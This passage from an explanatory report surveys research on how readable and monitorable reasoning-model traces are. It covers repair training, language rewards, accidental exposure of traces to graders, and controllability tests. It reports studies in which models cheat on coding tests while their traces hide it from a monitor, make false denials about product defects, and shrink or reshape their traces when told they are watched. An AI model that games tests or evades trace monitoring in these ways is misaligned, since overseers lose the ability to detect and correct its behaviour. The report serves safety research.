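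High mutual information does not guarantee readable text. If "marinade" always led to 8 and "vantage" always led to 24, these traces would score as well as clear English ones. To discourage such codes, Anwar and colleagues limit how much the trained model's outputs after a given trace can differ from the original model's. They measure the difference with χ² divergence, an alternative to KL divergence. The original model would not have reliably written 8 after "marinade", so the trained model would be penalized for learning to do so.

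This limit preserves the meanings words had when training began. If a model already used "watchers" in a private sense, as o3 did, the limit would tend to preserve that sense too. The method is therefore better suited to keeping traces informative than to translating an existing private vocabulary into plain English.

### Repairing three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues first created or reproduced three models with less informative traces, then tried to repair them.

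| Model | How its traces were damaged | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | A reward for shorter responses | Monitorability on GPQA Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 | 56% of the loss recovered |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | A reward for passing visible tests while evading a monitor | Monitor caught 1.4% of cheating solutions | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Fine-tuning on documents about hiding product defects from a monitor | Monitor caught 39.5% of false denials | 93.1% |

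Some of these results fall short of the abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability. For the most compressed model, the method recovered 56% of the average loss on GPQA Diamond, 42% on the broader MMLU-Pro test and 24% on AIME. In the coding experiment, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating solutions.

An appendix table adds some doubt about the size of the first result. It gives the repaired model a score of 3.47 on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the main text's 3.48 for the same model before repair. The table's scores are lower than the main text's throughout, even for models that were never compressed, so they may come from a separate round of grading.

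The compression result also provides little evidence about wording. A language model graded each trace for legibility and coverage, and the researchers combined the two grades. They plotted coverage and the combined score but not legibility alone. Most of the improvement could come from traces that include more steps, as might be expected because the repair makes traces longer.

### What this training did to accuracy

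Anwar and colleagues tried two limits on GPT-OSS-120B's outputs, and the table shows the model's accuracy under the looser one. They also applied the training to the original model, which gives the clearest measure of how much the training reduces accuracy.

| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, then trained for monitorability | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
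| Compressed | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Compressed, then repaired | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

The training did not clearly reduce accuracy. The changes in the original model's scores on GPQA Diamond (198 questions) and AIME (60 questions) were small for tests of that size. The compressed model improved on all three tests, perhaps partly because its traces became longer again. In a related test on GPQA questions, the repair raised the traces' median length from 230 to 311 tokens.

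Longer traces also take more time and computing power. On GPQA Diamond, the original model's traces grew from an average of 71 sentences to 115. On a set of ethical questions, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B wrote almost twice as many sentences after training.

In the coding experiment, the share of fully correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, although the training didn't reward correct code. The researchers then had the damaged model write code from the repaired models' traces. It solved 47.6% of the problems with their traces and 12.0% with its own. The damaged model could already write correct code, but its own traces had been leading it to cheat. The gain therefore came mostly from less cheating, and doesn't suggest that informative traces would make an honest model four times as accurate.

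Without the limit on outputs, only 20.7% of solutions were fully correct, and the monitor wrongly flagged 20.1% of those that did not cheat, compared with 3.9% with the limit. These figures varied widely between runs.

Anwar and colleagues deliberately damaged these models, and they acknowledge that the method may work less well on problems that arise naturally in stronger systems. A trace can also become more informative because the model behaves differently, not just because it describes the same behaviour more openly. In the product-defect experiment, false denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, so there was less deception for the repaired model's traces to reveal.

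### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it constrains | Measured cost in accuracy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's cold-start fine-tuning | Wording before reinforcement learning | 18.9 points below R1-Zero on AIME | Weak: confounded with the amount and type of training |
| Fine-tuning Magistral Small on a stronger model's traces | Wording before reinforcement learning | None on AIME or coding, where accuracy rose; 0.6 points on GPQA | Weak for readability: the examples also taught skills |
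| DeepSeek's language reward | Share of words in the target language | Little or none in maths, slight in coding | Moderate: direct comparison, but on one 7-billion-parameter model and without exact figures |
| Language reward for Llama 3.2 in Ukrainian | Share of words in the target language | 8.4 points | Moderate: direct comparison, but one small model and one weak language |
| Magistral's language bonus | Main language of the problem, trace and answer | None, according to Mistral | Weak: no published run without the bonus |
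| KL penalty | All movement away from a reference model | Unknown for readable reasoning | Very weak: mainly small, early systems |
| Separate summary | Only the text shown to users | Probably little or none | Indirect: the trace stays as it was |
| Prover-verifier games | Whether a small model can check a solution | Unclear; accuracy rose during training | Moderate for easier checking by people, weak for cost |
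| Mutual-information training | How well a trace predicts the output | No clear loss, but longer traces | Moderate for accuracy, weak for legibility alone |

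## Can rewarding readable reasoning make it less informative?

Rewarding a model for readable traces can lead it to reason in a way that produces readable text, or to write readable text that has less to do with how it reaches the answer. In the second case, the trace looks better but is less informative, and the model's behaviour may not change.

The size of this risk depends on what the reward measures. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward only counts words in the target language, so it measures form. A grader that scores traces for clarity or good sense rewards reasoning that looks good. A monitor that lowers the reward when it detects a plan to cheat favors traces without suspect content. The clearest evidence of harm comes from this last kind of penalty.

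### What each reward reinforces

Suppose a coding model makes four attempts at a task, all with traces in English. An attempt earns 1 point for passing the tests. A language reward like DeepSeek's adds 1 point if the trace is entirely in English, while a penalty for suspect content cancels the reward if the trace mentions cheating.

| Attempt | Tests only | Tests plus language reward | Tests plus penalty |
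|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheats, and the trace mentions it | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cheats, and the trace doesn't mention it | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fails | 0 | 1 | 0 |

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a language reward that adds 1 to every attempt doesn't change the advantages. The three passing attempts still get about +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. Training therefore reinforces cheating, but doesn't discourage the model from mentioning it. With the penalty for mentioning it, the genuine solution and the unmentioned cheat each get +1, while the mentioned cheat and the failure each get −1. Training now reinforces the genuine solution and the unmentioned cheat equally, and on a hard task the model may cheat far more often than it finds a solution.

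The effect of a quality grader depends on what it rewards. If it rewards tidy traces, it may give lower scores to traces with guesses and changes of mind, which a reader might want to know about. It may also give a lower score to a trace that mentions cheating, even without instructions to look for cheating, and so act as a weaker version of the penalty.

A language reward could still make a trace less informative indirectly. If a model reasons badly in the required language, it might do more of its reasoning in its activations and write text that doesn't reflect it. The Ukrainian experiment suggests that Llama 3.2 couldn't do this well, since it lost accuracy that it could have kept by reasoning in its activations.

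### OpenAI's experiment with a penalty

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports what happens when developers train against a monitor. It first shows how useful traces are to a monitor that plays no part in the reward. While OpenAI trained a frontier model on coding tasks, GPT-4o looked for attempts that got around the tests. For two widespread shortcuts, GPT-4o caught 60% of cases from the model's actions and outputs alone, and 95% when it also saw the trace.

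They then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. They instructed it not to change the tests, but nothing prevented it from doing so. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the tests as the model left them but failed after the researchers undid the model's changes. A GPT-4o monitor read only the traces. Under ordinary training, the model cheated more and more, and its traces made this obvious. By halfway through, the monitor caught almost every case.

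In another run, an attempt earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its trace. This model cheated less than the other one and produced more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. The traces read like ordinary work on the problem, so anyone relying on the monitor alone would have thought the cheating had stopped.

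Early in training, the penalty produced more genuine solutions and no extra cheating. This held even when the researchers made the comparison fairer by letting the monitor reject flagged attempts from the ordinary model. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating that got past the monitor began to rise quickly. The researchers detected this with an independent check for cheating, and a developer without one would not know when to stop.

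The cheating was simple, and a monitor that could see the model's actions might have caught it. Baker and colleagues also expect complicated cheating to be harder to carry out without reasoning about it in the trace, at least for now. But the basic result isn't unique to OpenAI's model, because one of the models that Anwar and colleagues damaged had also learned to cheat without alerting a monitor. Training can also teach habits that a model can't adopt on request, so it is little reassurance that OpenAI's models usually fail when told to word a long trace in a particular way.

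Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on traces. They accept that this may mean a slightly less capable or more expensive model, which they call a "monitorability tax". For users who want presentable reasoning, they suggest having a separate model write a summary. However, they suggest that developers might still supervise only part of the trace, and that a legibility objective like the one in prover-verifier games could even improve monitoring.

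### Keeping graders away from the trace

A developer that never trains against its monitor has more reason to trust it when it flags nothing. Anthropic (2025) says in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it continued its practice of "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not train against any monitoring of traces, apart from one deliberate exception and one error. The exception was using filters with access to traces to select some of the fine-tuning data taken from earlier models. By contrast, DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward model that scored the whole trace.

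The error exposed reasoning traces to the code that calculated rewards, which in some cases included models that judge responses. Anthropic reported that it affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, all in computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier mistake of the same kind, which exposed traces to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's traces had also been exposed to graders, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. The post praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its traces out of training. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had been given access to traces during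 some of its training too, which it discovered after building a system to search for such cases.

Anthropic revised its figures in August 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's disclosure gives the figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

| Model | Share of training attempts affected |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
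| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The OpenAI figure may refer to only part of the model's reinforcement learning, so it isn't strictly comparable with Anthropic's. Redwood's review had given 8% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's later estimate for Opus 4.6 was far lower. Mowshowitz treats the August figures as lower bounds. Anthropic admits that it has previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks and then found more.

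Rare leaks are hard to find by hand. Redwood suggests that someone could have found the 8% leak by reading the exact input to the reward for 100 random attempts. That sample would have had an over 99.9% chance of including at least one affected attempt, but only about an 18% chance if the leak had affected 0.2% of attempts. Redwood also suggests changing only the trace and checking whether the reward changes. This test is better suited to rare leaks because a program can run it on many attempts.

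### How much damage the accidents did

OpenAI concluded that its error was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft, one piece of evidence was that graders gave much the same rewards whether or not they could see the trace. Another was that a monitorability score, based on tests proposed by Guan, Wang and colleagues in *Monitoring Monitorability*, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

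The reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. A small, specific change remains possible. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowered the reward each time. This would happen in only 15 of every million attempts (1.5% × 0.1%), but the model might still learn to leave such goals out. Its traces would otherwise look the same, so the monitorability score might not change.

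The comparison of graders couldn't rule this out. Even two graders that cannot see the trace might disagree 3% of the time if their instructions differ slightly, which would hide a 1% effect of seeing it. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded traces, for example to see whether they would start to sound more confident. The traces did not change much with the amounts of training it tried, and all but one of the experiments graded more samples than the accidents had affected in any released model. These results are useful evidence about rewards for apparent quality, but weaker evidence about rare admissions, which might respond to training at a different speed.

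Anthropic's evidence is less reassuring. In April it said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, the August report concludes that the leaks substantially damaged monitorability, as seen in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has a secret side task. The report apparently found no other sign that the traces had become less faithful. Mowshowitz gives no figure for the damage, so the result is hard to compare with OpenAI's null result. Mythos Preview also had the largest known leak of the models in the table.

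Both cases also differ from a deliberate readability reward. The graders were meant to score the model's work, and nobody has shown what, if anything, they rewarded in the traces.

### Pressure that arrives indirectly

Training can shape the trace even when graders never see it, because the same network writes the trace and the answer, so a habit rewarded in answers can spread to the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude's traces reveal much less of its reasoning than those of OpenAI's models, and that this comes mainly from such spillover rather than from the accidents. He argues that Claude doesn't separate thinking from answering very strongly and sometimes does its thinking in the answer, where graders can see it. If he is right, some of what makes Claude's traces pleasant to read may also make them less revealing.

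Fine-tuning a model on an older model's transcripts can pass on the effects of training pressure on the older model's reasoning. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A commenter on Redwood's review worries that any fine-tuning on traces could teach a model that its reasoning should look nice. That concern would apply to DeepSeek's rewritten cold-start data, though the commenter doubts that the effect matters much if the fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning.

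Baker and colleagues describe subtler ways that training can shape the reasoning trace. One is through user preferences, if users see summaries of the reasoning before choosing between responses. Another is through fixing only the flaws that a trace monitor reports, because the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses continue to earn rewards. They had found no evidence that fixing flaws this way causes harm.

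### Rewarding form without losing content

Leaving a trace out of the reward also has a drawback if nobody can read it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a trace in French and a monitor that understands only English. The monitor fails even though the trace contains the information, just as it would if the information were missing. If another monitor succeeds, the problem must have been legibility, but if every monitor fails, nobody can tell whether the trace is unreadable or lacks the information. A language reward would fix the French case, and its formula gives the model no direct reason to leave anything out.

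Some evidence also suggests that the wording of a trace can change without disturbing the reasoning. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's traces on maths problems with paraphrases, and the model solved the problems just as well. In that domain, at least, the model relied on the ordinary meaning of the text. A model that gains from step-by-step reasoning on hard problems also can't move all of it out of the trace without losing accuracy. This constraint doesn't apply to short, simple decisions, such as the cheating in OpenAI's experiment.

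The published tests of language rewards, from DeepSeek, Mistral and the cross-lingual collapse experiments, measured language and accuracy but not whether a monitor could still learn as much from the traces. Arguments that these rewards are safe therefore rely on how the rewards work, while arguments that they are dangerous extrapolate from penalties on content. Kirchner and colleagues tested a reward for checkable text, with mixed results for the people who checked it. Anwar and colleagues' mutual-information objective made traces more useful to monitors, so training directly on a trace does not always make it less informative.

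Researchers could adapt OpenAI's coding experiment to test a language reward directly. They would replace the monitor's penalty with the language reward, use the monitor only to detect cheating, and compare how much it detects with and without the reward. They would need tasks on which the model normally mixes languages, since otherwise the reward would have almost nothing to change.

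## Does legibility erode further as outcome-based training grows?

People who expect traces to get worse often conflate three claims: that the wording becomes stranger, so a reader with the full trace understands less of it; that traces become shorter or disappear; and that models become able to reshape their traces, for example by avoiding a particular word when told to. Only stranger wording is a loss of legibility in the strict sense. If a model answers the pen problem with a bare "8", the answer is legible, but there is no reasoning to read.

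OpenAI's tests of its 2026 models show that reasoning traces have become shorter and that the models can reshape them more easily. There is less evidence that the wording has become stranger, and it is hard to tell how much outcome-based training contributed to any of these changes.

### Who expects erosion, and why

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said you can tell reinforcement learning is working properly when a model's reasoning is no longer in English. He offered no evidence. The idea is that if only the answer earns a reward, the model reasons in English only because of its pretraining, and a model that still does so may not have found the most effective way to reason. DeepSeek had a similar idea when it left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained.

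Korbak and colleagues made a more careful case in July 2025, suspecting that a large increase in outcome-based training could weaken the language habits from pretraining. But they also argued that models should still need a written trace for hard tasks, even if its wording drifts. A model would need sophisticated planning to carry out a serious cyberattack or copy its own weights unnoticed, and long chains of planning have to pass through the written tokens.

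By autumn 2026, two of the paper's authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were saying that erosion had begun. Their open letter with a third researcher, quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, states that "the monitorability of frontier models is degrading". OpenAI had recently dismissed all three. They link their dismissals to their efforts to preserve monitoring, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

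OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, objected to what he called "confused reporting" about the company's latest model. According to TNW (2026), people on both sides of this argument had worked together on the 2025 paper, and they agree on more than the dispute suggests. Pachocki expects current methods of checking whether models are aligned to degrade further, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The two sides disagree mostly about how far the erosion has gone and how much OpenAI's own choices have contributed to it.

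Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-based training puts no upper limit on drift, and they expect drift mainly when a model has to learn something new. If they are right, drift should grow as developers train models on tasks that no base model can do. But better pretraining would counteract this, because a stronger base model has fewer new skills to learn during reinforcement learning.

### Has the wording become stranger?

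As of early 2026, the evidence from OpenAI's models was mixed. o3's private words became more common during training, and GPT-5.3-Codex used far more non-Latin characters than GPT-5. But METR had limited evidence that odd language was less frequent in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than in GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a more recent assessment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Its raw reasoning was generally understandable, but unclear phrases were more frequent than before.

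AISI expects some of these phrases, but not all, to make sense to a reader with the right context, such as knowledge of the classification levels in a cybersecurity specification. The card gives no counts, and AISI tested only single exchanges in limited time. AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in later turns of a longer task. If that holds up, the problem would be worse for agents that work for hours than for a model that answers one question.

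OpenAI noticed a subtler change in how its models described working around a rule on some coding tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as normal code modularization (dividing a program into parts). OpenAI calls Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous and less legible, but doesn't think it is necessarily deliberate. The wording is ordinary English, so a search for strange vocabulary would not find it.

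The card also prints a few short traces. One from GPT-5.6 Sol begins, "We need need comply", as does the GPT-5 trace that Panfilov and colleagues recovered. The doubled "need" in their text therefore probably came from GPT-5 and not from an error in the recovery. The repetition seems to have lasted through several models, but it hardly makes the traces harder to read.

### Reasons to doubt that wording must get worse

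Some strong models still write their reasoning traces in ordinary English. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, solved a competition problem in mostly complete sentences. This doesn't show that English would survive outcome-based training without other influences, because Anthropic has not published how much of this training its models receive, and habits that it rewards in Claude's answers may spread to the traces.

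Nobody has measured a gain in accuracy from illegible text either. In Jose's test of QwQ, more legible and less legible attempts at the same question succeeded about equally often. This is a problem for Karpathy's prediction, which assumes that a model eventually finds something better than English. It is less of a problem for the idea that training reinforces useless leftovers, because these can build up without helping the model.

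Some legibility problems can also be fixed with little effort or loss of accuracy. A change to the sampling settings removed nearly all the gibberish from ZAYA1-8B's responses, and DeepSeek's language reward caused little or no loss of maths accuracy in its small test model. Anwar and colleagues improved monitorability in all three models they had damaged, so such a loss need not be permanent. Their method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not been damaged. However, developers have to notice a problem before they can fix it. A language reward would not fix o3's use of "watchers", because that is already an English word.

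*The unintelligibility is ours* argues that odd notes can be unfamiliar to readers without being opaque. A new nurse may be unable to read a colleague's abbreviations at first but read them easily by the third week. Clipped notes and o3's "watchers" are unfamiliar in this way, and some of Astra's phrases may be too, since AISI expects context to explain them.

The argument works less well for "vantage illusions parted illusions", which nobody has managed to interpret. It also depends on readers having time to learn. OpenAI released several models in 2026, and if each one has its own vocabulary, people may have to start again every few months.

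### Are traces getting shorter?

Outcome-based training doesn't always shorten traces. R1-Zero's traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as its accuracy rose. OpenAI's newest models, however, produce shorter traces than earlier ones, and this accounts for most of the recent loss of monitorability.

OpenAI measured the loss with tests from Guan and colleagues, in which a second model, the monitor, reads a trace and answers a question about what the first model did. The score is

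score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating attempts and correctly clears 90% of honest ones. Its score is the product of the two rates, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a third of the cheating attempts come with empty traces and the monitor misses all of those, it catches only 60% of cheating attempts overall. The score falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, even though the remaining traces are as readable as before.

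Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. OpenAI found that most of the overall gap came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty traces more often. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length.

It remained in two others. One involved health questions where the prompt included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed independent of that opinion. This is a failure of faithfulness that clearer wording would not fix.

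Astra may write less because it needs less written reasoning to solve problems. AISI tested the models on competition maths problems without any trace and estimated each model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person takes on problems the model solves half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its result.

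OpenAI found a similar improvement when it switched off Astra's reasoning, including on tasks that required an immediate number, where the model could not work through the problem in its answer. In an independent test that Understanding AI cites, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. Astra therefore seems unusual even among frontier models. If outcome-based training alone had this effect, other developers' models would probably be closer to Astra.

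When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less of it, and some successful runs at the highest reasoning settings contained no reasoning text at all. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its working on maths problems that require a long trace. Korbak and colleagues' argument predicts this. Models still need text for the hardest problems, but the number of problems that require it is shrinking.

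Developers also have a financial reason to shorten traces, whatever the training reward is. Inc. Russia describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, and the extra text becomes expensive across millions of requests.

The trend may have continued after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a set of professional tasks while using 22% fewer output tokens. The figure does not separate traces from answers, so the traces may have shrunk by less, or not at all. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new model is better at evading trace monitoring in some tests.

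### Can models reshape their traces?

In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities released CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measures CoT controllability. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of traces that comply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* explains that this score is a proxy for a model's ability to hide reasoning from a monitor, which is much harder to test directly.

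The researchers tested 13 models, according to Harsh Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Seven were from OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, and the open models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B), three were from Anthropic, and the other three were DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. OpenAI reports that no current frontier model scored above 15.4%.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.1% on following instructions about its reasoning, and most models stayed below 10%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36.1%, well above the maximum OpenAI reported, possibly because OpenAI no longer counted it as a current frontier model. When the instructions applied to the final answer instead, the models complied 37.8% to 69.3% of the time, so they generally understood the instructions.

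The models sometimes wrote that they had failed. GPT-5.2, which had to avoid the word "XOR", wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used the word four more times.

Larger open models had somewhat more control over their traces, and longer reasoning reduced that control. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their controllability scores by up to four percentage points. Controllability fell by more than a factor of ten in OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as it trained on maths problems with reinforcement learning. At the time, this suggested that more outcome-based training would make it harder for models to disguise their reasoning.

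Astra changed that picture six months later. The table shows OpenAI's results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, along with AISI's separate tests.

| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that followed the instruction (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Traces that followed the instruction (AISI) | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in maths without a trace (AISI) | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

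AISI's percentages are much higher than OpenAI's, perhaps because its tests involved shorter traces or easier instructions. Both organizations found a large increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. OpenAI compared traces of similar length, so Astra's tendency to write less does not explain the increase it found. The increase also appeared in all three of OpenAI's question sets and across eight types of instruction.

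In one example, the models had to alternate between capital and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether and how to obey, and GPT-5.6 Sol mostly switched to symbols. Astra complied immediately, beginning its trace with "SuRvIvAl PrObAbIlItY". All three chose the right answer. Astra's trace is unpleasant to read, but anyone who knows the physics can follow it.

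Another instruction told the models to think about anything except the question, which asked for the name of an official. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Its trace is in clear English but contains nothing about how it found the answer. The model probably just had to remember a name, so it had no working to write down.

A high controllability score is therefore weak evidence about legibility. Controllability could even improve legibility, because a model that can alternate its capitals on request could presumably also write in full sentences on request. Asking was clearly not enough to make long traces from earlier models legible. OpenAI doesn't report asking Astra for full sentences, and OpenAI and AISI both found that control still weakens as traces get longer.

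### Why reinforcement learning can raise or lower control

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026), an OpenAI study, examines the causes of these changes. According to Inc. Russia, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It considers four possible causes and measures monitorability indirectly, by how well a model reasons without a trace and how well it controls its trace.

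| What changed | What the study links it to |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Better reasoning without a trace |
| Some changes of architecture | Better reasoning without a trace |
| Reinforcement learning | More control over the trace, in some cases |
| Training on data that models generated | More control over the trace, in some cases |

The study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a base model predicts the next token better. Pachocki and colleagues take these results together to indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as OpenAI scales up.

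The effect of reinforcement learning on control depends on the model and its training tasks. The study's finding that it can increase control is therefore compatible with the tenfold fall in March, which came from one small model trained on maths. OpenAI also writes in Astra's system card that the increase in control during reinforcement learning sets Astra apart from previous models.

Several differences could explain this. The small model's training didn't reward following instructions, so the model could lose the ability without losing reward. A frontier model probably trains on many tasks that do include instructions, and learning to follow them in answers could carry over to the trace, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Trace length may also matter, because reinforcement learning on maths often makes traces longer, and longer traces are harder to control.

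The best clue is that Astra's control over its traces rose together with its ability to reason without them. A model that can solve a hard problem without writing anything is freer to fill its trace with something else than a small model that needs the trace to work through the problem. OpenAI reports this as a correlation. In September it was still investigating the cause, though it was fairly confident that the increase did not come from grading the traces directly.

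The effect of model-generated data could have a similarly mundane explanation. If models that follow instructions closely wrote much of the training text, a new model would see many examples of carefully controlled writing. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests a more worrying possibility, that pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' traces. The post criticises OpenAI for not considering this in the system card. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

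Both of the study's measures are only proxies, as OpenAI acknowledges. A controllability test shows whether a model can change its trace when asked, but a monitor's success also depends on whether the model would do so without being prompted. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. Similarly, a model that can solve a half-hour maths problem without a trace may still write out its reasoning when it has the chance. Neither measure depends on whether a reader can understand the trace, so a model's wording could become much stranger or much plainer without changing its scores.

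### More computation before each token

Astra also computes each token differently from earlier models. A conventional language model passes information through its stack of layers once per token. Understanding AI reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model can repeat some layers before writing each token. A model with 100 layers that runs each layer twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory.

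The case for reading reasoning traces rests partly on the fact that conventional models pass information only forward through their layers. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers only as a written token. As a rough illustration, suppose a calculation needs 600 sequential layer steps. A model with 100 layers has to spread them over at least six tokens. If it runs through its layers twice for each token, three tokens are enough, so there is less text for a reader to check.

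Pachocki replied to critics that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra's extra depth is modest, and it would be surprising if depth alone had raised the time horizon in maths more than eightfold. Critics worry more about future models. If a little looping makes models better and cheaper, developers will be tempted to use more of it, and each written token will then account for less of the reasoning.

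OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its traces, but the system card doesn't give the evidence for this. The lifecycle study links some architectural changes to better reasoning without a trace. Because that ability increased along with control over traces, the two are hard to separate completely.

Pretraining changed over the same period. OpenAI has published a graph of its base models' perplexity, and Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, but that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He also mentions a concern that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity. The OpenAI models in the March study therefore predate this improvement, while Astra came after it.

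A comparison between Astra and its predecessors can't isolate the effect of outcome-based training, because pretraining and architecture changed too. Measurements taken during Astra's reinforcement learning are more useful, since the base model and architecture should have stayed the same. They are the best public evidence that reinforcement learning itself can affect control over a frontier model's traces, but they don't measure whether a reader can understand those traces.

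### No public series for legibility

No developer appears to have published measurements of how the legibility of a frontier model's traces changes as outcome-based training increases. OpenAI's *Metagaming* paper tracks a few of o3's words through training but does not measure how much of its text a reader could understand. DeepSeek's curve for language consistency comes from a model with 7 billion parameters and would not detect nonsense written in the right language.

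In the paper accompanying OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the frontier scale of late 2025. This is reassuring about those models, but a monitor that can interpret clipped notes could score just as well while the text became harder for people to read. The study also predates Astra.

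OpenAI probably has the data for a series of legibility measurements. It reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment, so it must be collecting traces at several stages. Outsiders have some of the tools, because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of their test data and the code for computing the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They lack the raw traces of closed models at different points in training, but they could start with open models. The OLMo 3 run that showed the fall in controllability could also show whether the traces became harder to read, although a small model trained only on maths may be a poor guide to Astra.
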